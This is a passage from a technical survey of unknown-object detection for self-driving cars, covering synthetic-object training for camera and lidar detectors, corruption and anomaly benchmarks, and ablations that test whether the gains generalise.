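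If Grounding DINO finds neither object, the program deletes the box, and the repainted patch counts as background. This is correct if the patch is empty, but if Grounding DINO has missed a strange-looking object, the detector learns to ignore that object, an error that Ilyas and colleagues showed to be harmful. The check also limits the labelled unknown objects to things that Grounding DINO can recognise.

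The finished set has 10,702 images with 15,604 labels for inserted objects and 82,197 for known ones, so inserted objects make up 16% of the labels. An image contains about 1.5 inserted objects on average and at most three.

Ilyas and colleagues then fine-tune three detectors pretrained on large general datasets. Each detector has seven known classes and one extra class for all inserted objects. It learns to locate and classify these objects as it does cars, so in use it returns "unknown" boxes directly, without a separate OOD score. Two of the detectors are versions of DINO-DETR, a transformer detector unrelated to the foundation model DINO despite the name. One has a ResNet-50 backbone and the other has the much larger Swin-L. The third detector is Grounding DINO, which needs a name for the extra class. Ilyas and colleagues chose "anomaly" because the detector's text encoder splits "OOD"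 into two meaningless pieces.

### SynOE-OD's results on OoDIS

For the OoDIS benchmark, which counts every unknown object separately, the detectors also trained on 2,975 Cityscapes images with 5,568 inserted objects. The zero-shot baseline is Grounding DINO with several prompts combined and no training on inserted objects. The table gives box AP, and the last column weights each test set by its number of images, as OoDIS does.

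| Detector | RoadObstacle21 | RoadAnomaly21 | Fishyscapes | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGainS | 8.1 | 11.7 | 15.6 | 11.1 |
| Zero-shot baseline | 48.5 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 36.2 |
| SynOE-OD, DINO-DETR with ResNet-50 | 48.8 | 26.9 | 35.3 | 41.3 |
| SynOE-OD, DINO-DETR with Swin-L | 57.6 | 25.7 | 35.9 | 46.0 |
| SynOE-OD, Grounding DINO | 55.6 | 29.4 | 39.2 | 46.5 |

All three versions beat the baseline on every set, by margins ranging from 0.3 points for ResNet-50 on RoadObstacle21 to 16.5 for Grounding DINO on Fishyscapes. On RoadAnomaly21, part of the gain comes from tighter boxes. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the Swin-L version scores 32.1 there, slightly below the baseline's 33.3. The Grounding DINO version's scores on this set varied across training runs with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so the ranking of the three versions there is uncertain.

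The comparison with the baseline can't separate the effect of the inserted objects from that of the street scenes. Fine-tuning also trained Grounding DINO on ordinary traffic and on which classes count as known, and this alone could remove many false "anomaly" boxes. The results for DINO-DETR are clearer here because Ilyas and colleagues also trained a version on the same nuImages scenes without inserted objects. Even when they counted all of this version's boxes as unknown, its AP on RoadObstacle21 was only 12.

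RoadAnomaly21 remains the hardest set. Its web pictures differ from car camera images in viewpoint and object size. Many also show dense groups of objects, whereas the training images have at most three inserted objects, spaced well apart. A detector that has never learned to separate neighbouring unknown objects may draw one box around several. If three sheep of equal size stand side by side, a box around all of them has an IoU of one third with each, so it counts as one false box and three missed sheep.

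Results by size support this explanation. On RoadAnomaly21, the AP of the Grounding DINO version falls from 64 on objects larger than 96 by 96 pixels to 7 on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. On RoadObstacle21, it falls from 87 to 46. Small size alone therefore can't explain the low score on RoadAnomaly21, since the detector does much better on small obstacles that stand alone on the road.

AP doesn't show how many obstacles a car would notice, but Ilyas and colleagues also report counts for the ResNet-50 version trained only on nuImages. On RoadObstacle21 it found 474 obstacles, drew 471 false boxes and missed 83 obstacles:

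precision = 474 / (474 + 471) = 50%

recall = 474 / (474 + 83) = 85%

The ID-only detector, trained without inserted objects, also had 50% precision, but its recall was only 25%. SynOE-OD found over three times as many obstacles at the same precision, but it still drew more than one false box per image, so a car that braked for every "unknown" box would brake constantly.

On RoadAnomaly21, the ID-only detector has higher recall than SynOE-OD (61% vs. 57%), but it also makes over five times as many false detections (6,772 vs. 1,222) and has lower precision (6% vs. 26%). Some of these false detections are probably correct boxes on ordinary cars and people, because the test counts every box from the ID-only detector as unknown. Its high recall is not very surprising, since most animals look more like a pedestrian or a vehicle than a road, and a detector that returns enough boxes will cover many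 of them.

### SyncOOD trains a classifier for existing boxes

*Can OOD Object Detectors Learn from Foundation Models?* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) presents SyncOOD, a method that uses similar images but leaves the detector unchanged. GPT-4 suggests objects similar in size and use to a known class, such as a mannequin or a scarecrow for "person". Stable Diffusion paints them over known objects, and SAM corrects the boxes. A filter then compares the detector's features for each new object with those for the object it replaced. It keeps only moderately similar pairs, because nearly identical features often mean that the edit failed, and very different ones often mean that the image is distorted. A small three-layer network learns to separate the remaining generated objects from real known ones.

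Liu and colleagues tested SyncOOD on the benchmark introduced with VOS, after removing suggested classes that matched the test classes. With a detector trained on BDD100K, SyncOOD had an FPR95 of 22.7% on COCO pictures and 13.0% on OpenImages, with AUROCs of 95.4 and 96.3. They list FPR95 figures for SAFE, which trains a similar small network, that are ten and three points worse. But Lee and colleagues later measured SAFE with another detector and got figures only about one point worse than SyncOOD's, so part of SyncOOD's lead may come from differences between detectors. The evidence is better for Pascal VOC because Liu and colleagues reran SAFE on their own detector. FPR95 on COCO pictures was 36% with SyncOOD and 51% with SAFE.

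Their other experiments with the Pascal VOC detector show why the object should appear in an ordinary scene. When Stable Diffusion painted the same classes as separate pictures instead of inserting them, FPR95 on COCO rose from 36% to 52%. Treating the whole edited scene as the outlier, instead of only the boxed object, gave 48%. A classifier trained on separate pictures can use the unfamiliar background to recognise the outliers, so it learns less about the objects. The number of generated images mattered much less, with FPR95 at 37.8% for 2,000 images and 36.7% for 14,000.

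Like the other methods that score detected boxes, SyncOOD can't recover objects that the detector overlooks.

### Dream-Box trains the region-proposal stage

*Dream-Box* (Isaac-Medina and Breckon, 2025) uses generated objects to change which regions a Faster R-CNN proposes. It replaces known objects with strange variants and counts these as objects when training the region-proposal stage. The layers that classify boxes and correct their edges learn only from real known objects. A small additional network uses each box's energy score to classify it as known or unknown.

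They create the variants in two ways. One uses 20 text prompts that describe impossible versions of a known class, for example a transparent bus that seems both solid and liquid. The other starts with the vector that represents the class name and adds noise:

modified vector = vector of the class name + σ × ε

A small σ gives an ordinary bus, and a very large one gives an image with no recognisable object. Isaac-Medina and Breckon tried five values, and 2.5 did best. Even at that value, some buses looked like buses and one dog disappeared. They edited only objects larger than 2,000 pixels, because Stable Diffusion tended to erase smaller ones.

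The Dream-Box detector is trained on the Pascal VOC classes, and the unknown objects in the test come from 930 COCO images. Generating training objects with text prompts gave an FPR95 of 59.4% and an AUROC of 80.4, while generating them with noise gave 65.0% and 79.3. The ordinary energy score, which requires no generated objects, had 56.9% and 83.7, and VOS had 47.8% and 89.0. Isaac-Medina and Breckon call Dream-Box comparable to traditional methods, but it did slightly worse than the simple energy score. One likely reason is that some generated objects, such as a melting bus, still belong to a known class, so labelling them unknown may blur the boundary between known and unknown objects.

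The test also doesn't measure the effect of the most interesting part of the design, training the proposal stage on unfamiliar objects. This training should help the detector notice such objects, but confirming that would require a measure such as unknown recall. The gain might be small, because the class layers have never learned from an unknown object and may treat a proposed region containing one as background.

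### Whether unknown objects should have their own class

Isaac-Medina and Breckon argue against adding an extra class for unknown objects, as SynOE-OD does. Real unknown objects may look quite different from generated ones, so a class learned from generated examples might not recognise them. The detector labels a box "unknown" only if the box's features resemble what it learned for that class. With the energy score, a box counts as unknown if it fits none of the known classes.

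Bare asphalt, like an unknown object, fits none of the known classes. In a detector with the classes car and pedestrian, raw values of −2 for both give an energy of 1.3, whether the box contains a mattress or an empty lane. Without an extra class for unknown objects, another part of the detector has to separate objects from road. In Dream-Box, the proposal stage does this, but it also learned from generated objects, so it may have the same difficulty with real ones.

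Ilyas and colleagues reply that an extra class is already established in image classification and segmentation, and that their extra class transfers to real objects. Their detector learned only from generated unknown objects, yet it found 474 of the 557 real ones in RoadObstacle21. This is good evidence that an extra class can generalise, although some of the obstacles belong to classes on the list of 90.

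These results don't show that an extra class works better than an energy score, because the two groups used different detectors, generated objects and tests. STUD's poor results with an extra class don't show which is better either, because its outliers weren't whole objects. A direct comparison would train the same detector on SynOE-OD's images, once with an extra class and once with an energy score, and measure recall and precision for unknown objects on real roads.

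### Whether inpainted objects train better than pasted ones

POC provides the most direct comparison between inpainting and pasting, though for segmentation models. De Jorge and colleagues fine-tuned three methods that mark anomalous pixels, once with COCO objects pasted into Cityscapes images and once with objects of the same classes painted in by Stable Diffusion. The table gives AP over pixels.

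| Method | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, pasted | Inpainted | RoadObstacle21, pasted | Inpainted | RoadAnomaly21, pasted | Inpainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | 64.5 | 73.0 | 94.8 | 96.0 | 94.7 | 92.1 |
| RPL | 58.4 | 69.2 | 94.3 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 68.0 |
| RbA | 70.9 | 78.9 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 91.1 | 89.4 |

Inpainting raises AP by 8 to 11 points on Lost and Found, whose scenes most resemble Cityscapes. It makes little difference on RoadObstacle21 and lowers AP for all three methods on RoadAnomaly21. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the web images in RoadAnomaly21 differ too much from Cityscapes for realistic training objects to help. This would explain why AP doesn't improve, but not why it drops by ten points for RPL.

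On RoadAnomaly21, Loiseau and colleagues also found no advantage in inpainting unknown objects rather than pasting them. A version of RbA scored 78.4 when trained without unknown objects, 85.3 with pasted ones and 84.8 with inpainted ones. Training on only the most realistic of their generated images gave 84.9, and they suspect that realism matters little for training. But they hand-picked only 656 of the 23,040 images, so better quality may have made up for the smaller number.

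*ClimaOoD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a newer method, aims to correct the errors of size and position that inpainting leaves. It generates entire street scenes in clear weather, rain, fog and snow, chooses places on the drivable surface, and scales each region by its distance before painting an object there. The resulting training set has 10,230 images and 93 types of unknown object. Training RbA on these images instead of its original data raised its AP from 78.3 to 81.3 on RoadAnomaly, an older set of 60 web pictures. The new data changed the weather, scenes and objects as well as the placement, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of these changes. Placing the same objects correctly in one training set and at random in another, with the weather unchanged, would isolate the effect of placement.

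## Shift tests and inserted objects for lidar-based 3D detectors

A lidar sensor sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, so it measures distances that a camera detector has to infer. Each reflection becomes a point with three coordinates and an intensity (the strength of the returned light). A scan contains tens of thousands of points or more. A 3D detector uses these points to produce boxes, each with a position in metres, a length, width and height, a heading, a class and a score. Many detectors first sort the points into a grid of small cubes (voxels) or vertical columns (pillars), which they can process much like an image.

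The number of lidar points an object returns falls with the square of its distance. If a sensor's beams are 0.4° apart vertically and it takes a measurement every 0.2° horizontally, a crate 50 cm wide and 50 cm tall returns about 100 points at 10 metres but only about four at 50 metres. With half as many beams, the crate returns about two points at 50 metres.

A new sensor or mounting height therefore changes how every object looks, even in clear weather. A beam that points 5° downwards meets the road 19 metres ahead if the sensor is 1.7 metres above the road, and 25 metres ahead if it is 2.2 metres above. Software can correct the coordinates for the new height, but the beams still hit different parts of each object, such as more of a car's roof. According to *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026), bad weather also weakens reflections, adds false points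 from drops and flakes in the air, and makes the points on objects sparser.

### Robo3D's simulated corruptions

Image corruptions such as JPEG compression don't apply to lidar. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces eight corruptions for point clouds, each at three strengths, and applies them to the validation scans of four driving datasets.

| Corruption | What the program does to the scan |
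|---|---|
| Fog | Weakens reflections with distance and moves some points into the fog |
| Wet ground | Weakens reflections from the road and deletes the faintest |
| Snow | Places random flakes in the path of the beams |
| Motion blur | Shifts every point slightly at random |
| Missing beams | Deletes all points from some beams |
| Crosstalk | Shifts some points a long way, like interference from another car's lidar |
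| Incomplete echo | Deletes some points on vehicles and bicycles, as dark paint can |
| Cross-sensor | Deletes some beams and thins out the others |

The fog simulation resembles the one for cameras, but the pulse has to cross the fog twice. An object at distance d that returned an intensity i in clear air now returns

i_fog = i × exp(−2 × α × d)

where α describes the density of the fog. With α at 0.02 per metre, an object 50 metres away keeps 14% of its intensity, whereas the camera formula leaves 37% of its colour. If the fog itself would reflect more light than that, the program replaces the object's point with one in mid-air.

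The main measure, mean corruption error (mCE), compares a detector's errors with those of CenterPoint, a common lidar detector. Suppose a detector has an accuracy of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 at the three strengths of fog, and CenterPoint has 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Their errors add up to 1.8 and 1.5, so the detector's corruption error in fog is 1.8/1.5, or 120%. The mCE is the average of this error over the eight corruptions. A second measure is the share of clean accuracy that a detector keeps, like rPC for cameras.

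Kong and colleagues tested 34 detection and segmentation models on Robo3D. Models with higher clean accuracy often had lower corruption errors, but the share of accuracy they kept under corruption stayed flat or fell. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) uses two of Robo3D's corrupted datasets to test models trained only on clean scans. None of the eight corruptions moves the sensor, so Robo3D does not test the effect of mounting height.

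Some researchers also include data from real weather in such tests. For example, *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses 442 real foggy samples as well as simulated rain, fog and sunlight.

### Better results in heavier snow

In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) took five detectors trained on clear-weather scans and tested them on WADS-3D, a set of 4,100 labelled frames from real roads in Michigan in which falling snow makes up to 28% of the points. For all five detectors, AP for cars rose with the amount of snow in the air, whereas simulations usually predict that detectors get steadily worse as snowfall increases.

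Filtering out the snowflakes improved AP by 6.7% on average, so the flakes did hurt detection, but AP still rose from light to heavy snowfall. AP also rose with heavier snowfall on a Canadian dataset recorded with a different lidar, although filtering made almost no difference there.

Cars in the heavy-snow frames returned more points, and the number of points on a car and its distance were the two best predictors of whether a detector found it. Yang and Bos suggest that snow lying on a car enlarges its surface and scatters light back to the sensor better than shiny paint does. This is plausible but untested, and the heavy-snow frames may also show different streets. Scanning the same parked cars before and after a snowfall would test the explanation. The result doesn't show that detectors work better in snow than in clear weather, because every WADS-3D frame contains some falling snow.

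Robo3D simulates snowflakes in the air but not snow on the cars, which may have mattered most in Michigan.

### Inserting unknown objects into a scan

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (Huang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) tests a detector on unknown objects by adding them to scans from KITTI, a German driving dataset. The detector, PointPillars, was trained to detect cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The added objects came from the driving simulator CARLA, from unusual vehicles in the Waymo dataset (such as diggers and scooters), and from KITTI itself. The KITTI objects included bicycle racks, potted plants and signs that the detector had wrongly detected as pedestrians.

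An inserted object has to satisfy several physical conditions to look like part of the scan:

- **Point density.** An object moved from 10 to 30 metres should keep only a ninth of its points. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping each object at its original distance and only rotating its position around the sensor. This also keeps the scanned side facing the sensor, which matters because the far side has no points.
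- **Occlusion.** A pulse stops at the first solid surface. An object one metre wide at 10 metres should hide a strip three metres wide at 30 metres, so the program ought to delete the points there. If a parked car stands in front of the new object, the object should lose points instead.
- **Ground contact.** Coordinates start at the sensor. If the original sensor was 1.7 metres above the road and the new one is at 2.2 metres, an uncorrected object floats half a metre above the asphalt. A slope can cause the same error.
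- **Intensity.** Sensors measure reflected light on different scales, so the values need adjusting.

Huang and colleagues adjusted the intensities and kept new objects from overlapping existing ones. They did not create shadows, arguing that the detector's training had already included objects pasted without shadows. They list more realistic placement and intensity as future work.

They kept an object only if the detector reported it as a known class with confidence above 0.3. As in the usual camera benchmark, objects without a box don't count. The table shows FPR95 for three scores.

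| Score | All objects | CARLA | Objects KITTI ignores | KITTI false detections | Waymo vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34% | 10% | 21% | 36% | 52% |
| Mahalanobis | 51% | 37% | 54% | 60% | 44% |
| Normalising flow | 27% | 20% | 31% | 16% | 33% |

The best method depends on where the objects come from. A tester who used only CARLA objects would have chosen the softmax score, which accepts half of the Waymo vehicles.

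### Rare classes as unknown objects

In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2024) argue that a method could recognise inserted objects by their missing shadows or odd intensities. They therefore leave the test scans unaltered and treat nine rare classes in nuScenes as unknown, including animals, debris and strollers. They also remove every training scene that contains one of these objects, so the detector never learns to treat them as background. The removed scenes made up about 35% of the training data, but the detector's AP fell only from 55.6 to 54.1.

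On this benchmark, a normalising flow similar to the one that had done best on inserted objects had the worst FPR95 of all the methods, at 86%, compared with 45% for the softmax score. The detector, sensor and dataset also changed, so the missing shadows may not be the cause, but success on inserted objects does not guarantee success on real ones.

The benchmark is itself biased, because 3,332 of its 4,513 unknown objects belong to a single class of things that people push or pull, such as wheeled bins and trolleys. Only 37 are animals, so a method could miss every animal and its score would hardly change.

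### Rescaling known objects

Kösel and colleagues also need unknown objects for training, and make them by stretching and squeezing known ones. For each scan, their program randomly picks half of the labelled objects that have at least five points and draws separate scaling factors for each object's length, width and height. Each factor has an 80% chance of lying between 0.1 and 0.5, and otherwise lies between 1.5 and 3. For example, factors of 0.3, 2 and 0.4 turn a pedestrian 0.6 metres long, 0.6 wide and 1.7 tall into a slab 0.18 metres long, 1.2 wide and 0.68 tall, roughly the shape of a low sign.

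The detector stays unchanged. A small network takes the detector's features at the centre of the box, the box's dimensions and the class outputs, and learns to distinguish real objects from rescaled ones. The network adds about two milliseconds per scan.

Rescaled objects break some of the same physical rules as inserted ones. Squeezing a car to a third of its length packs its points three times as densely, and shrinking an object around its centre lifts it off the road. Kösel and colleagues accept this because only the training data are unrealistic. The small network could still learn to identify unknown objects by dense or floating points, which real unknown objects don't have.

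The results suggest that rescaling helps some detectors and hurts others. In 2026 the same group tested rescaling and a newer method, ALOOD, on two versions of CenterPoint.

| Method | FPR95, voxels | AUROC, voxels | FPR95, pillars | AUROC, pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 44.6% | 88.9 | 46.0% | 90.4 |
| Energy | 73.8% | 82.2 | 89.2% | 78.8 |
| Rescaling | 37.0% | 89.0 | 66.7% | 84.2 |
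| ALOOD | 37.3% | 90.2 | 38.8% | 91.2 |

With voxels, rescaling lowers FPR95 by almost eight points compared with softmax, although AUROC barely changes. With pillars, rescaling is clearly worse than softmax, which needs no extra training. Whether rescaling helps therefore depends on details of the detector whose effect a developer can't easily predict.

*ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) uses no artificial objects. It trains a small network to turn the lidar features of a known object into the vector that CLIP's text encoder gives to a phrase such as "This object is a pedestrian". On the road, an object counts as unknown if its vector fits none of the known classes. ALOOD gives similar results with both detectors.

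False alarms remain a problem, as with cameras. The nuScenes validation set contains about 45 known objects for each unknown one. If the voxel detector drew a box around every object, the network trained on rescaled objects would correctly flag about 2,800 unknown objects at the 95% threshold and wrongly flag about 10,200 known ones, so only about one alarm in five would be right.

### OpenAD tests new places and new classes together

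Tests with inserted objects or rare classes keep the surroundings familiar, whereas *OpenAD* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines unfamiliar surroundings with unfamiliar objects. Xia, Li and colleagues selected 2,000 scenes from five driving datasets recorded with different sensors in different countries. They labelled 6,597 unusual objects that the original datasets had left out, such as open manhole covers, cement blocks and a motorcycle under a rain cover. With the existing labels for common objects, the benchmark has 19,761 objects in 206 classes.

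A vision-language model searched the validation and test sets for unusual scenes, and people checked its choices. They then drew 2D boxes around the objects. If an object had enough lidar points, a program grouped neighbouring points into a candidate 3D box, which people corrected. Otherwise, they drew the 3D box by hand, using several camera views. Starting from images allowed them to include cables and nails on the road, which lidar alone can't pick out. A vision-language model also proposed the class names, with about 90% accuracy, and people verified them.

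This procedure may favour models of the same type as the first model. A scene enters the benchmark only if that model detects something odd in it, so the benchmark probably underrepresents objects that such models miss.

A predicted 3D box counts as correct if its centre is close enough to that of the labelled box and its name is close enough in meaning to the label. The distance limits range from 0.5 to 4 metres. CLIP measures the similarity of the two names, so "bin" and "dustbin" can match. The table separates scenes from nuScenes, which all the models had trained on, from scenes in the other four datasets. It also separates classes in the nuScenes training set from new ones. The last four columns give average recall in per cent.

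| Model | AP | nuScenes, trained classes | nuScenes, new classes | Other datasets, trained classes | Other datasets, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 13.8 | 44.2 | 0.0 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| BEVFusion (camera and lidar) | 15.6 | 59.9 | 0.0 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| Find n' Propagate (lidar, open-vocabulary) | 8.9 | 18.5 | 10.8 | 23.4 | 7.5 |
| OpenAD-G (camera and lidar, open-ended) | 15.1 | 14.5 | 11.2 | 26.5 | 17.0 |
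| OpenAD-G with BEVFusion | 16.3 | 64.8 | 10.6 | 39.1 | 16.9 |

CenterPoint and BEVFusion score zero almost entirely because the rules require the correct class name, and these specialised detectors can output only the ten names they were trained on. A perfectly placed "pedestrian" box on a cement block therefore counts as a miss. Measuring recall without the name requirement would show how many of these objects they locate.

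The loss in new places is more informative. BEVFusion's recall on the classes it was trained on fell from 59.9% to 20.6% outside nuScenes. Recall rose there for both open models, so the drop can't be explained just by harder scenes. OpenAD-G gets its 2D boxes and object names from a model trained on a much wider range of images. Only the small network that converts the boxes to 3D was trained solely on nuScenes.

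Xia and colleagues also merged the boxes from both kinds of model and removed duplicates. This combination has the highest recall on trained classes and almost matches OpenAD-G's recall on new ones. Its AP is only 0.7 points above BEVFusion's, partly because open models also draw boxes around things such as the sky, or draw several boxes around parts of one object.

### Sorting objects by position instead of class

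For braking, the type of an object can matter less than whether it is in the way. Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, therefore trained a detector with only two classes, harmful and harmless. An object is harmful if enough of its base lies inside a danger zone about one lane wide in front of the car. The zone turns with the steering angle, and its length depends on the speed:

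length in metres = 2 × speed in metres per second + minimum safe distance

The detector, a modified BEVFusion, receives a camera image, a lidar scan, the speed and the steering angle. It does not receive the zone and has to learn the rule from labelled examples. All the data come from CARLA. The training and validation sets contain vehicles, pedestrians and various static objects. The test set adds 11 new types, including a barrel, a hay bale and a cardboard box. The table gives AP on a scale from 0 to 1.

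| Objects | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Validation set, known types only | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Test set, all objects | 0.715 | 0.72 |
| Test set, known types, ignoring boxes that match no object | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Test set, new types, ignoring boxes that match no object | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Test set, new types, counting all such boxes as errors | 0.65 | 0.35 |

AP for harmful objects fell from 0.79 to 0.715 on the set with new types. The new types don't explain the whole drop, because AP on known types was only 0.74 in the test set, even with some false boxes ignored. Within that set, AP was almost as high for harmful objects of new types as for known ones. A common mistake was marking an object as harmful one or two frames too early, which is unlikely to cause an accident.

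The position rule probably contributes little to the result. Once the detector has located an object, a short formula can determine whether it lies in the zone. Putting a box on an object of a new type is still the difficult part. Training with two classes may help with this, since the detector learns to box vehicles, people and props without having to distinguish between them.

The rule also ignores what an object might do next. Under the rule, a child running towards the lane counts as harmless until she enters the zone, while an empty shopping bag inside the zone counts as harmful. Taha and colleagues call the rule a simplified first step, and it would need changing for fast roads. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the formula adds 60 metres to the minimum distance, but a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 64 metres to stop, even with no reaction delay.

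CARLA provides exact labels, and its geometry is consistent, so objects cast shadows in the scan and stand on the road. But the new objects come from the same library of digital models as the known ones, and the simulated lidar is identical in training and testing. The new types include no animals and nothing soft or tangled except perhaps the shopping bag. Wet surfaces, black paint and falling snow affect the scan only as far as CARLA's developers have modelled them. A result from CARLA is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector with a real sensor would find, for example, a dead deer on a wet road.

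### Real anomalies in the STU dataset

For *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) recorded real objects on real roads with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras. They staged 68 of the 70 sequences, and the other two show objects they came across on public roads, such as a bucket on a highway. For the staged scenes, one person placed chairs, monitors, surfboards and other objects on a quiet road while two others watched for traffic and a fourth drove past at up to 50 km/h.

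They checked that none of these objects appeared among the miscellaneous objects in their training data. CODA also has lidar scans, but some of its unusual objects, such as traffic cones, may occur in training sets.

STU tests segmentation, so a method has to mark anomalous points instead of drawing boxes. The task is hard because a scan has around 100,000 points and a typical anomaly has fewer than 50. A method that marked every point of a 50-point anomaly, but also wrongly marked 1% of the other points, would have a precision of about 5%.

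The researchers adapted five camera-based methods to lidar. The best AP over points was 5.2, from an ensemble that measures disagreement among three networks. RbA, one of the leading methods for camera images, had an AP of only 0.8. The researchers note that methods do much better on camera datasets. The scarcity of anomalous points explains only part of the gap, because results per object were also poor. The ensemble outlined only 17% of the anomalous objects accurately enough, and the best method by this measure reached 26%.

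Many errors were confident misclassifications. The networks often labelled large anomalies as pedestrians or vehicles, and in one example they labelled a chair on the road "other vehicle" with high certainty. Scores based on the network's confidence can't catch such errors. Newer papers that use STU include *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) and *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

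STU's labels extend to 150 metres, but the test counts only objects within 50 metres that have at least five lidar points. The distance limit comes from SemanticKITTI, the main training dataset, whose labels stop at 50 metres. That is enough distance to brake at town speeds, but on a motorway a car would have to recognise an object such as a chair from farther away, where it returns far fewer points.

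## Testing whether added objects teach a detector about unknown classes in general

A detector trained with added objects may find more real obstacles without having learned anything general about unknown objects. For example, it may find the deer in the test images only because they resemble the generated deer in its training images. Testers have to rule out several such explanations, each with its own control, before they can conclude that the added objects taught the detector about unknown objects in general.

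| Other explanation for the better score | Control |
|---|---|
| The added objects include the test classes | Remove those classes, and separately remove as many others |
| Pretraining had already shown the test classes | Start from weights trained without them, or test on objects that the pretraining data lack |
| The training scenes resemble the test scenes | Train on the same scenes without added objects |
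| The detector returns more boxes | Compare recall at the same number of false boxes |

The best evidence comes from SynOE-OD, which paints unusual objects into street scenes and trains detectors with an extra class for them. Ilyas and colleagues ran many ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of a method at a time. The ablations cover every row of the table except the one on pretraining.

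### Removing the test classes

Twenty of the 90 classes that SynOE-OD paints into scenes also occur in the test sets. Eleven are animals, which appear in RoadAnomaly21, and nine are debris such as cardboard and tyres, which appear in RoadObstacle21 and Lost and Found. Ilyas and colleagues retrained their detectors without these classes, which removed 2,741 of the 15,604 inserted objects. To measure how much of any loss came from having fewer and less varied objects, they separately retrained the detectors without 20 classes that occur in none of the tests, such as lamps and printers, which removed 2,772 objects. The table gives box AP.

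| Detector and test set | All 90 classes | Without the 20 test classes | Without 20 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, RoadObstacle21 | 48.7 | 47.2 | 48.3 |
| ResNet-50, RoadAnomaly21 | 26.0 | 25.8 | 25.9 |
| ResNet-50, Lost and Found | 32.0 | 30.5 | 31.5 |
| Grounding DINO, RoadAnomaly21 | 29.3 | 28.4 | 27.7 |
| Grounding DINO, Lost and Found | 29.2 | 25.6 | 25.1 |

If the detectors had mainly learned to recognise the 90 classes, removing the tested ones should have lowered their scores much more. The ResNet-50 version lost at most 1.5 points. Grounding DINO lost about four points on Lost and Found whether or not the removed classes occurred in the test, and slightly more when they did not. Variety therefore seems to matter more than an exact match with the test classes.

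The removed classes have close relatives among the remaining ones. The list contains about 60 animals, so a detector that loses 11 of them still trains on about 50 others. The experiment shows that training on some animals helps with other animals. A harder test would be to train a detector without any animals and test it on animals, or to train it only on animals and test it on debris.

De Jorge and colleagues ran a similar control with segmentation models. They inserted 25 classes of unknown object into test images, then trained models on either the same 25 classes or 80 classes from COCO. On the altered Cityscapes images, Mask2Anomaly reached an AP of 95.8 when trained on the test classes and 94.7 when trained on the COCO classes. RPL did better with the COCO classes, reaching 94.3 compared with 93.2. The larger number of COCO classes may have made up for their less exact match to the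 test classes.

Results for pasted objects suggest that detection can still depend on how closely unknown objects resemble the added ones. With ordinary training on COCO objects, the classifier of Hölle and colleagues reached a pixel-level AP of about 92 on two test sets with animals and unusual vehicles. It reached 74 on a version of Lost and Found with boxes and pallets unlike COCO's objects. Those obstacles are also small, so the difference can't be attributed to class alone.

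### What the detector already knew from pretraining

Even when sheep are removed from the inserted objects, the detector has already seen sheep in earlier training. Both DINO-DETR versions of SynOE-OD start from weights trained on COCO, which labels sheep, dogs, elephants and chairs, and Grounding DINO starts from weights trained on much larger collections. The class-removal experiment therefore can't show how well either detector would find an object it had never encountered.

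Pretraining alone doesn't explain the results either, because the ResNet-50 detector trained without inserted objects started from the same weights and did far worse on real obstacles. But training on ordinary street scenes may have taught the detector to treat sheep and chairs as background, and the inserted objects may mainly have prevented this. In that case, the inserted objects preserve what the detector learned about these classes in pretraining and teach it little about others. Repeating the experiment with weights pretrained without the test classes would help separate the two effects.

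One ablation does show an effect of pretraining. Grounding DINO needs a name for its extra class, and Ilyas and colleagues trained it on the same images and boxes once with "OOD" and once with "anomaly". Changing the name from "OOD" to "anomaly" raised AP on RoadAnomaly21 from 21.4 to 26.9, barely changed it on RoadObstacle21, and lowered it from 27.4 to 25.7 on Lost and Found. AP on known classes was practically the same.

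Grounding DINO's text encoder gives "anomaly" and "obstacle" similar vectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (identical directions would give 1). The similarity between "OOD" and "obstacle" is only 0.21. The gain of 5.5 points on RoadAnomaly21 therefore probably comes from what the model had already learned about the word "anomaly". "Object" has a similarity of 0.71 to "obstacle", but a third training run would be needed to tell whether it works as well.

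The same generated objects can also help one network much more than another. De Jorge and colleagues trained three segmentation networks to name six kinds of animal, using only animals painted into Cityscapes images. They then tested the networks on real animals in Pascal VOC photographs. The table gives mean IoU.

| Network | Trained on generated animals | Trained on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
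| DeepLabv3+ | 30.4 | 80.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 65.5 | 94.4 |
| Segmenter | 92.4 | 94.8 |

For Segmenter, the generated animals were almost as good as real ones, but DeepLabv3+ learned little from them that carried over to photographs. DeepLabv3+ was pretrained on a smaller collection, ImageNet with 1,000 classes, whereas ConvNeXt and Segmenter used a version with about 21,000. Pretraining can't be the whole reason for the differences, because ConvNeXt and Segmenter still differed by 27 points. A developer who uses an augmentation method with a different network can't assume that it will work as well.

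### How many objects, and which scenes

Ilyas and colleagues also varied the share of training images that contained inserted objects, using the original scenes for the rest so that the total stayed at 10,702. The results are for the ResNet-50 detector.

| Images with inserted objects | Known classes | Lost and Found | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.4 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 12.0 |
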